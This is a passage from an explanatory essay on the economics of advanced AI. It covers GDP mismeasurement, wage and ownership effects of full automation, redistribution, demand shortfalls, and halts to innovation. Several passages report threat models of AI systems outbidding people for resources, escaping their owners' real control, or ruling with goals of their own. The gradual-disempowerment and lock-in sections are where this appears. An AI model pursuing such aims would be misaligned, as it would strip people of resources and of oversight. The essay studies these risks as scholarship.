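The errors can be large. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to track the quality of products in nearly a century of Sears catalogues. Existing price indexes imply that Americans' consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990, or 2.6% a year. After adjusting for quality, the researchers estimated that it grew 39-fold, or about 4.2% a year.

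AI itself is now a case of this kind. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. US spending on AI computing grew by just over 140% in both 2024 and 2025, but quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000%. They also calculate an "AI GDP", the value of AI output minus inputs such as electricity and staff. For 2025 it was about $250 billion at market prices. In chained 2023 dollars it was $31 trillion, which is roughly the size of the whole American economy and far more than buyers would have paid for that output.

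If all of this improvement had passed into final goods and services, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call these figures upper bounds, because they measure quality by benchmark scores, and a model that scores higher may be no more useful for writing a routine email. They do not think the error noticeably affects headline growth today. They expect it to matter more if AI starts to replace workers, because the benefits of earlier technologies such as the internet were limited by how much people could do with them.

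Trammell's problem would remain even if statisticians had perfect data, including the exact value of every free app and home-cooked meal. The invention of string quartets, for example, would still lower GDP growth.

### What growth figures could hide

Measured growth could therefore look like stagnation while technology improves rapidly. Trammell (2025) gives an example in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. An economy with one good grows by 2% a year until an advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity rises by 30% a year for both goods, and people put all the extra capacity into the second. At the end of that period, they consume 66 units of it for every unit of the first. After that, the quantity of the first good doubles every year, but productivity stops rising for the second. The first good accounts for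 only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year. That is slower than before automation, although everyone is far richer.

Conversely, GDP could grow enormously while people gained little, if machines produced ever more of today's goods and nobody invented new ones. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world in the 1830s, could buy as many carriages as he wanted, but he died of an infection that a few dollars' worth of antibiotics could probably cure today.

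Trammell's odds allow for both slow and explosive growth. Unless something in fixed supply holds GDP back, to which he gives a 1 in 3 chance, he expects full automation, with growth peaking at perhaps a million to ten million times today's rate, a figure he bases on how fast octopuses multiply. But he is so uncertain about this that he leaves a 1 in 4 chance that the peak is less than ten times today's rate. Together these give

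1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2,

so he puts the chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate at about even. These are personal judgements, and he says he is better at producing ideas than at weighing them against each other.

Slow growth in this sense could still transform the world. Growth of 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, would make the economy about 700 times larger in 25 years. Some of the limits Trammell lists exist only because people would choose to spend money on natural beaches, historical artefacts or the company of other humans. A government could make GDP grow explosively again by banning the rental of beaches and all paid human work, but people would be worse off.

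### How much depends on the assumptions?

Advances in technology can stop raising GDP growth entirely only if people eventually have enough of each good. In the example with two goods, people always want more of the first, though less and less strongly, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. If growth in the first good kept accelerating, GDP growth would accelerate too, at 1/67 of the pace. If there were a limit to how much satisfaction the first good could provide, its share of spending would shrink to nothing and GDP growth could fall to zero.

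A limit on how much people want is plausible for food or films, but less so for computing power, weapons or territory. In a discussion under Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argues that measured growth will be rapid as long as some people want things without limit, such as planet-sized computers. GDP weights goods by spending, so a few very rich owners with such wants could be enough to sustain that growth.

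To hold back GDP growth, new goods also have to grow slowly for at least part of their history. Trammell acknowledges that many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than older goods, and that inventions like these raise GDP growth. Tadepalli adds, in the same discussion, that new goods have tended to need a lot of human labour. If machines made AI's new goods from the start, those goods might never slow the economy down. Trammell replies that new goods need not grow slowly for ever. In his model of free goods, each one grows slowly only while people spend heavily on it, and that is enough to hold back GDP growth.

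Riedel's other objection is that this is essentially Baumol's point about slow sectors, and that automation gives no special reason to expect it. Trammell largely accepts the first part, but points out that economists usually attribute such slowdowns to work that only humans can do, whereas his version can occur when machines do everything. He also thinks the slowdown's timing would be tied to automation, because the advances that automate production would also create new goods. Even so, he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and new goods that grew unusually fast could add to the boost.

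His examples also leave out investment, because people in them consume everything they produce. If an economy spent 20% of its GDP on building robots and built twice as many each year, that alone would add about 20 percentage points to growth for as long as that share held steady. An industrial explosion like the one Binder describes would therefore be easy to see in the statistics. Trammell's argument is a strong reason not to treat GDP growth as a measure of how much AI has improved people's lives, but a much weaker reason to expect slow measured growth, especially while the number of robots is still growing rapidly.

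### Other measures of prosperity

Trammell does not expect any single number to replace GDP, because people want to know different things. He would track energy consumption to see how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe. Energy consumption would rise in an industrial explosion whatever people bought, but a cure for cancer might barely affect it. He thinks real GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world feels as if it is changing, if people's attention to things is roughly proportional to their spending on them.

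He rejects a return to fixed prices. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices would soar, though the world would hardly look different. Adding more components to GDP does not solve the problem either. *Growth and well-being*, from Microeconomic Insights, explains how Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption with leisure, inequality and mortality. Their index corrects real omissions, but it depends on the order of past inventions if its consumption figure does.

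Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a measure of living standards based on how much people will pay to stay alive. In an example from Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers who accept one extra death per 10,000 in return for $1,000 more a year each implicitly value a life at $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the satisfaction they get from one more dollar. It rises if life improves for any reason, including new medicines, cleaner air or greater freedom.

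To get from the VSL to welfare, one has to know how the value of an extra dollar changes, and interest rates reveal this. Suppose savings earn 4.7% a year and people discount the future by 1% a year. They will save until a dollar next year is worth about 3.7% less to them than a dollar now. This gives the formula

growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the VSL + discount rate − interest rate.

This method needs no measure of inflation or real consumption. In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones calculate that the American VSL grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With the rates above, welfare grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, so it was almost seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Under the usual method, which converts consumption into satisfaction with a fixed formula, welfare only about doubled. Trammell and Jones think new and better goods may explain the gap.

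The result is fragile, because an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes annual growth by the same amount. If the right interest rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. The pattern over time is also hard to believe. The slides show welfare growing by 10.1% a year in the 1940s, then falling by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024.

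Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* lists other possible reasons for a rising VSL. For example, people may have become more afraid of death because fewer believed in heaven, or they may have come to see jobs such as coal mining as more dangerous even if the jobs had not changed. In either case, the VSL would have risen without any improvement in people's lives.

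## Would people share in the growth?

Growth models usually measure living standards by output per person, which is reasonable while most people live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, so growth has reached most households through their pay. If neither production nor research needs people, most income goes to whoever owns the machines. Output per person can then rise enormously while the typical person is no better off.

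The average wage can rise even when labour's share of income falls a long way, because it equals that share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker doubles while the share falls from 60% to 45%, the average wage rises by half. By the measure used in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the American share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages, provided the economy still needs workers.

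In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share drops from 60% to about 45%. These two effects almost cancel, so total wages are only 0.5% higher, while capital income is 81% higher, according to a summary by the website The State of AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment reaches nearly 12%. Many people would therefore be worse off even though total wages had not fallen.

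### Pay capped by the price of compute

Restrepo finds that full automation puts a ceiling on pay. No employer would pay a worker more than it costs to rent enough compute to do the same job. If AI can do every task that growth requires, output becomes

output = p × (Q + H),

where p is the output that one unit of compute produces, Q is the stock of compute, and H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers. Total wages are p × H. As Q grows and H stays the same, labour's share tends to zero.

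Suppose 100 people all work, each could be replaced by one unit of compute, and p is 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 1,900 |
| Total output | 200 | 2,000 |
| Output per person | 2 | 20 |
| Wage per worker | 1 | 1 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 5% |

Output per person has grown tenfold while wages have stayed flat. If ten of the 100 people own all the compute in equal parts, each owner's income rises from 11 to 191, and the other 90 people still earn 1.

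This example keeps technology fixed. Restrepo's equations for an economy with automated science imply that better technology raises p, and wages rise with it. In the earlier example, where output grows by 66% a year and technology by 16%, wages would also grow by 16%. Workers would get richer very quickly, even though labour's share would still tend to zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn more. In a competitive market, employers would have to match those earnings.

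That guarantee applies to workers as a group, so people whose rare skills once earned high pay could still lose most of it. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in a zone without AI would need land, for example, and might have to outbid solar farms for it. Restrepo expects AI to ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy.

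### Why wages might fall

Equipment can cause the same problem as land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital can become either robots that work alone or equipment for people. When robots become more productive, owners move capital out of equipment until both uses earn the same return. Workers then have less equipment and produce less. If capital has a weight of one third in human production, making robots four times as productive halves wages. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps workers then has to improve at least half as fast as robots do. Researchers would have strong incentives to work on robots instead, because there would be many more robots than workers.

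Whether people share in the growth also depends on natural resources and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Labour's share of income tends to zero in each of these cases, which assume that new technology improves machines, not workers.

| How well machines replace workers | Are natural resources scarce? | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|
| Well, but not perfectly | No | Rise quickly |
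| Perfectly | No | Stagnate |
| Well, but not perfectly | Yes | Rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Fall towards zero |

If natural resources are not scarce, doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If they are scarce, each extra machine leaves less land and energy for workers and other machines. But when natural resources earn 5% of income, wages still rise under Trammell and Korinek's formula as long as the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is below 20. Even a small difference between what people and machines do well could therefore keep wages growing.

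One such difference might be that customers want a human to do the work. Korinek suggests childcare, sport and religious services as examples. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist over an AI that was always available and knew them perfectly. He accepts that some of this work may stay with people because replacing them would use too much compute. But if their pay rose above the cost of that compute, firms would automate the work.

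Who loses from full automation also depends on what delays it. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If software is the obstacle, workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn unusually high pay, but their wages drop suddenly once a new system can do the last of their tasks. High wages in an occupation are therefore weak evidence that its workers are safe from automation.

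### Who owns the machines?

Once wages are a small part of income, living standards depend mainly on ownership, transfers and prices. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare inequality in American income and wealth using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

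Owning a house may not give people much of a share in the growth. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to become less important.

Until now, when the rich accumulated capital, the extra machines lowered the return on capital and raised the wages of the people who used them, which partly offset the rise in inequality. Full automation would end this offset. If wealthier families also earned higher returns, the gap would keep growing. In just over nine years, a fortune earning 40% a year would double relative to one earning 30%. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and methods that make their workers more productive.

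Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the argument combines many separate assumptions, including assumptions about how fast equipment wears out, whether returns differ between investors, and who really pays a tax on capital. If machines last only a few years, for example, their owners must spend much of their income replacing them.

Prices also matter, because a flat wage buys more if machines make goods cheaper. Land, however, may become more expensive. If landowners keep earning 5% of total income while output grows tenfold, total rents grow tenfold too. A worker who spends 30% of a flat wage on rent could not afford the same home if its rent rose that much, because it would be three times the wage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable. Trammell and Patel expect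 the very rich to compete for beautiful beaches rather than ordinary houses around Kansas City, though solar farms and robot factories could eventually raise the price of land generally.

### Sharing the income

In the example of the 100 people, a 10% tax on output, paid out equally, would give everyone 2 units and raise the income of someone without compute from 1 to about 3. So a fairly small transfer could make everyone richer than before.

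Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income, an equal payment to everyone | Simple and universal | Expensive, and falls behind the economy unless payments rise with it |
| Basic capital, a share of firms for everyone | Payments rise automatically with capital income | Works only if people cannot sell their shares |
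| Tax on capital, including robots and compute | Taxes the income that grows fastest | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Tax on the use of AI models | Can reduce inequality early on | Software becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income |
| Tax on land | Nobody can move land abroad | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Tax on consumption | Does not discourage investment | Usually takes a larger share of poor people's income |

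Growiec and colleagues favour basic capital or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. They expect chips and robots to become the scarcest input once AI can do all mental work, so most income would go to the owners of that hardware and a tax on AI models would raise less and less.

Taxes on capital would probably need international agreement. The payments would also depend on politics. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think governments that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent the public. Owning shares might give people more security than a yearly payment, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could take their shares too.

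### Could output shrink for lack of buyers?

If most people lose their income, it is unclear who would buy the extra output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines take over the fishing and harvesting, and could produce 10,000 units a day. But the workers no longer have any pay, and the owners want only 200 units in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

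In a more general version, output equals total spending:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − m),

where m is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. When labour earns 60% of income, m is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 supports output of 100. If labour's share falls to 5%, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output then falls to 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

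This result holds only if owners want little more than they already have and their savings do not fund new machines. If they spent or invested about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, output would stay at 100. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) relies on a similar assumption in its basic model, that owners spend nothing in the industry whose workers they replace. Such an industry can shrink without the whole economy shrinking, because the owners may spend the money elsewhere.

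Imas also considers what happens if savings can pay for investment. Interest rates would normally fall until firms borrowed everything that owners saved. If rates cannot fall far enough, firms borrow less than owners save, and output falls. In his example, output falls from 100 to about 37 unless investment rises from 15% of output to more than 50%.

But full automation should make investment more attractive. In the earlier example of robots that build robots, investors would earn 40% a year before wear and tear, so interest rates would not have to fall to zero. This could hold even if owners did not want more fish, since they might want longer lives, spacecraft or simply larger fortunes.

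Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely. He expects people to find new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and video games, and governments to act before output shrinks. But he thinks weak demand could make growth slower than many forecasters expect. His preferred remedy is a public investment fund that pays dividends to all citizens, like the Alaska Permanent Fund, with stakes that nobody can sell.

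Output can also shrink because people save too little to maintain the economy's machines. This is the opposite of the first case, in which owners save more than firms can invest. In a model by Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young workers save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for the machines. Automation lowers wages, so the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point as the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

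*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats the shift in income from workers to owners as a change in the money available for investment. If owners save a larger share of their income than workers do, the shift can pay for more machines and raise output, but this need not help people who own nothing. In one case from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation makes total consumption 18% higher and the capital stock 63% larger than without it, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but give up those gains. Growth that leaves poorer households worse off seems a more likely danger than a collapse in demand, because it can happen even while people still want to buy more.

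### Output that people do not consume

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so most production still serves human wants fairly directly. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could change even without a sudden AI takeover. Firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers might outcompete those that wait for human approval. People could gradually lose control of what the economy produces. Eventually, most economic activity could serve the operations of AI systems, for example by building computing centres to run calculations that no human wanted or understood.

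Output per person would be a poor measure of living standards in such an economy. Suppose 100 people consume all 200 units that an economy produces. Later it produces 2,000 units, but 1,850 go into machines that serve the aims of AI systems and only 150 go to people. Output per person has risen tenfold, while consumption per person has fallen by a quarter. The machines would count as investment in real GDP, whoever benefited from them.

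Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for resources or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Entertainment and conversation with AI might still be almost free, so some low prices could be a misleading sign of abundance while food or housing became scarce.

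Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own property and reinvest the income. If the AI part starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year, while the human part grows by 5%, the AI part becomes larger in about 22 years. Inequality among people might even fall during that time, so neither GDP per person nor a Gini coefficient would show that people's share of the economy was shrinking.

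One objection is that people own AI systems and can tell them what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that markets might become too fast and complex for owners to supervise, leaving them with legal title but little real control. How much control they would lose is uncertain, because they could use trustworthy AI systems to watch over their interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI would keep advancing uninterrupted while people lost power. Before the handoff, unrest or mass unemployment could disrupt AI research. Afterwards, research would still need power stations and chip factories, which people might be able to shut down.

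Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue when AI first displaces workers. If AI systems used most output for purposes other than human consumption, these taxes would raise too little, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource, such as a fish stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people value consumption today over later.

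Whether people share in the growth depends on whether they own the robots or have some other secure claim on what the robots will produce. A falling share of consumption in GDP would not by itself prove that people were losing out, because during an industrial explosion they might choose to build robots first and consume more later.

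## Could society stop innovating by choice or by lock-in?

Whoever controls the machines might one day decide against further research, or find that it no longer pays. This would be stagnation rather than a plateau, because AI could still improve technology and no physical limit would be near. A shortage of buyers, by contrast, would leave existing machines idle but would not necessarily stop anyone from inventing better ones.

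### When inventing stops paying

A firm invests in research because it expects to sell the result for a while before rivals catch up. Suppose an invention costs $10 million to develop and earns $4 million a year until someone copies it. Ignoring interest, the firm needs a lead of two and a half years to recover its costs. If AI lets rivals copy the product in six months, the invention earns only $2 million, so no firm would fund the research.

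Aghion and colleagues model a related problem in an appendix. Innovation there has two stages. First, a new general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, arrives as a by-product of people's experience with the previous one. Human researchers then invent a product that uses it, and the inventor earns monopoly profits until a product based on the next technology takes over the market. Average growth is

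growth = ln Q ÷ (T1 + T2),

where Q is the factor by which each new product raises productivity, T1 is the average wait for a new technology, and T2 is the average time researchers take to put it to use. If Q is 1.5, T1 is 20 years and T2 is 10 years, growth is about 1.4% a year. If AI cut T1 to zero and people did as much research as before, growth would triple to about 4.1%.

But inventors would also lose their profits sooner, so fewer people would do research and T2 would lengthen. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as T1 approaches zero, human research disappears and growth ends.

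Their equations do not support such an extreme result. When T1 is zero, the model reduces to the simpler one at the start of the appendix, in which people keep doing some research if any is worth starting. Faster arrival of new technologies can therefore discourage research and slow growth, but growth ends only under a stronger assumption, such as that rivals can copy any invention immediately.

Aghion and colleagues add two qualifications. If speeding up the first stage costs money, firms will stop paying for it once nobody turns the new technologies into products, so the process limits itself unless AI's ideas are almost free. If machines also perform the second stage, as they would after the handoff, the problem disappears and growth can be explosive again.

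Somebody would still have to pay for compute, materials and tests. In the example above, if AI also cut the cost of the invention to $100,000, a nine-day lead would recover that cost, and a six-month lead would leave a large profit. Private research therefore survives if its cost falls faster than the time rivals need to copy the result. Drug development is at greater risk, because trials remain expensive and a rival can copy a successful drug without repeating the search for it. Patents, prizes and public laboratories could help.

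Weak incentives alone are unlikely to end research for good, because so many remedies are available. But governments would have to adopt them, and some firms would lose from new technology. In announcing the 2025 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts it creates.

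### When people prefer safety

People might also give up research as they get richer, because they have more to lose. Extra consumption adds less and less to their lives, while each year of life becomes more valuable. Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compares research to Russian roulette. Nearly every discovery raises consumption, but a few could kill many people, so a rich enough society may decide to stop doing research.

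Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turns this into a rule for when to stop using a dangerous AI that speeds up growth:

v(c) = g ÷ δ.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain, g, is larger than the expected loss, δ × v(c). Here g is the growth rate of consumption with AI, δ (delta) is the chance each year that AI kills everyone, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6.

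Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year at a risk of 1% a year. Then g ÷ δ is 10, and people should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number γ (gamma). At γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and with today's consumption set to 1,

v = 7 × c − 1.

This reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. People should therefore stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a total extinction risk of about 4%.

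At γ = 1, doubling consumption only halves the value of an extra dollar. People should then continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. But if the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g ÷ δ falls to 5, and they should stop at once for either value of γ.

Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration, and the evidence on γ is mixed. He cites two studies that followed the value of life over time and found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which fits γ = 2. A comparison across many studies found that the value of life rises more slowly than income. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who considers the risk of extinction worse should stop sooner.

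Medicine changes the result a great deal. In a second model, people decide once whether to accept AI at a one-time risk of extinction. At γ = 2, they would accept a risk of at most 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they would accept 29% for the same 10% growth. Valuing their lives more makes people less interested in consumption, but it also makes them want medical research.

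A preference for safety may therefore redirect research instead of ending it. In the fuller model in *Life and Growth*, scientists can work on either consumer goods or ways to save lives. As people get richer, more scientists choose to work on saving lives, and growth in consumption might slow from 4% to 1% a year. GDP growth does not slow in the long run, because medicines and safety equipment count as output. The health share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, though Jones notes that researchers may simply have followed the growth in health spending.

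### Would stopping be safe?

Jones's stopping rule assumes that the danger ends when people stop using the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress keeps the risk at its current level. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

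Faster progress can be safer because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year until technology has improved tenfold, when better defences remove it. At 2% growth, the tenfold improvement takes 116 years and the total risk is 11%. At 10% growth, it takes 24 years and the total risk is 2.4%. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall towards zero.

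The argument fails if the danger comes from the experiments themselves. If each of 100 planned experiments has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, running them faster doesn't change the total risk, but cancelling them removes it. The argument can also fail if dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones do not. Stopping one hazardous line of research while continuing work on vaccines may therefore be safer than stopping all research or speeding all of it up. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

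All of this assumes that somebody recognises the danger and can still act on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if advanced AI systems acquire fixed goals before anyone understands the risk, those systems may never take the necessary precautions.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Governments have so far struggled to make anything permanent, because leaders die, successors change policy, soldiers rebel and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove most of these causes of change. They call a feature of the future locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. They mainly argue that AGI would make lasting lock-in possible, and say little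 about how likely it is.

The argument has three parts:

- **Preserving goals.** A written constitution cannot answer questions its authors never considered, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that understands its goals and consult it about new cases. Computers can correct copying errors almost perfectly, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.
- **Carrying them out.** AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers whose loyalty a government now needs. If some systems' goals shifted as they learned, the institution could reset them, have others supervise them, or restart the original mind and ask for its judgement.
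- **Resisting opponents.** With enough loyal AI systems, an institution that already dominated the world could watch for threats and suppress them.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long even in "complete stagnation". Halting all technological progress would be an extreme way to protect the institution's goals, because the institution would never have to decide how to apply them to new situations. But it might eventually be fatal, because complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and a civilisation without better space technology could not leave.

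But lock-in does not require stagnation. An institution could permanently guarantee elections or ban certain weapons and still let research continue. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that technological progress alone would change an institution's goals much. They also expect technological maturity to make societies more stable, because no new invention could shift the balance of power. In that case, the plateau would come first and help cause the lock-in.

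### Would rulers who never die stop research?

A ruler who expects to live for centuries has more to fear from disruptive technology. If new inventions bring a 1% chance each year of losing power, a ruler with 20 years to live faces a total risk of 18%, but one who expects to live for 1,000 years is almost certain to lose it. The yearly risk could also be much higher after the handoff. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up the inventions and social changes behind wars and shifts of power, which might bring a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders might then have to make society much more stable just to stay safe during a normal lifetime.

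This is a reason to suppress technologies that could be used to overthrow the ruler, but a weaker reason to suppress all research, because a ruler who hopes to live for centuries needs better medicine and protection from disasters. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons or leaving for space without permission. AI is the important exception. If the institution relied on older AI systems because their goals were more stable, better ones could threaten it. It might then ban AI research, which would slow progress in every field that depended on better AI.

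Longer lives might also matter less than the argument assumes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, which suggests that most lose power for other reasons. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An immortal ruler might therefore make a surviving regime more rigid without making it much more likely to survive.

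A permanent halt would also need enforcement, which could be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power roughly equal to a human brain's rented for $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch each of 8 billion people 24 hours a day would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $7 trillion, which a much richer world could afford. A halt might not need such close surveillance, but a ban on AI research would require monitoring chips and software as well as weapons.

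Stable goals are the least certain requirement. The AI systems would have to want what the institution wants and keep wanting it as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues think this is probably achievable with enough time and effort, partly because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban competing ones, but they can't rule out every source of drift. If people failed to control advanced AI, Finnveden and colleagues think rule by AI systems with other goals would be more likely than people carrying on as before. Those systems might or might not want new technology.

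### Competition between countries

The most direct objection to a halt is that any country that kept innovating would overtake those that stopped. Suppose one country produces 1% of the world's output and keeps growing, while everyone else's output stays constant. It would produce more than all the others combined after about 230 years if it grew 2% a year, 48 years if it grew 10% a year, and less than seven if its output doubled every year. After the handoff, even a country with few people could overtake the rest if it had enough compute, energy and materials. The others could delay being overtaken by building more machines of known designs, but their output would have to grow nearly as fast.

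Outside pressure can end a halt to innovation, as it did in Japan. The country almost completely suppressed guns while it was fairly isolated, but when an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm. Foreign competition can also undermine belief in a system, as Caplan thinks happened in the Soviet Union when party members saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

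This objection holds only while an independent rival exists. If the major powers agreed on a halt and controlled the supply of chips, a small country might never get far enough ahead to resist them. Governments have often struggled to keep such agreements because each suspects that the others will cheat. AGI might make agreements easier to keep, since rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems the military power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues note that a world government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence that one won't form. Aliens could also be rivals, but probably not for billions of years.

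Competition therefore makes a halt to innovation by one country unlikely to last, but it doesn't rule out a halt by all of them. It also does less to protect research that adds little to a country's power. A country that stopped improving its weapons or factories would soon fall behind, but it might lose no power by giving up research into a rare disease.

### Choosing to have enough

Some economists think rich countries should deliberately limit growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe post-growth as a group of views that reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy nations. Their reasons are that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries is already slowing. They want an economy that provides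 "enough for all within planetary boundaries".

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI developed to serve endless growth could treat people as one more resource to exploit. They propose "satisficing", which means meeting several essential needs at once without pushing any goal to an extreme. Governments would cap energy and material use, partly through compute budgets for AI. Communities would practise "collective self-limitation" by deciding through democratic debate how much is enough.

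They still support some innovation. They favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use for particular problems, over systems that make decisions on their own, and they support AI that helps human scientists explain the world. They also list research among the kinds of work that people enjoy and that AI should not take over. A society that followed this advice would choose not to reach the handoff, even if it could. Technology might still advance, but with a fixed compute budget and a stable number of researchers, progress would fade unless research became easier.

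Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on what people would go without. The claim that extra income adds little to wellbeing is more convincing for more of existing goods than for new ones, such as a cure for dementia. Post-growth policies could still favour medical research, since health is one of the needs they aim to meet. Caps would be harder to enforce, because AI companies could move to countries without them. O'Neill and colleagues suggest governing AI as a global commons and developing it in an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. This would require rivals to agree, which competition makes difficult.

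### Halts that people could reverse

People can reverse a halt if they still have the power to end it and the knowledge and equipment to start again. A later citizens' assembly could raise a compute cap, and a parliament that saw research decline could strengthen patents or pay for laboratories. Jones suggests it may be best to delay a dangerous AI until safety work has lowered the risk. That proposal assumes people can resume development later.

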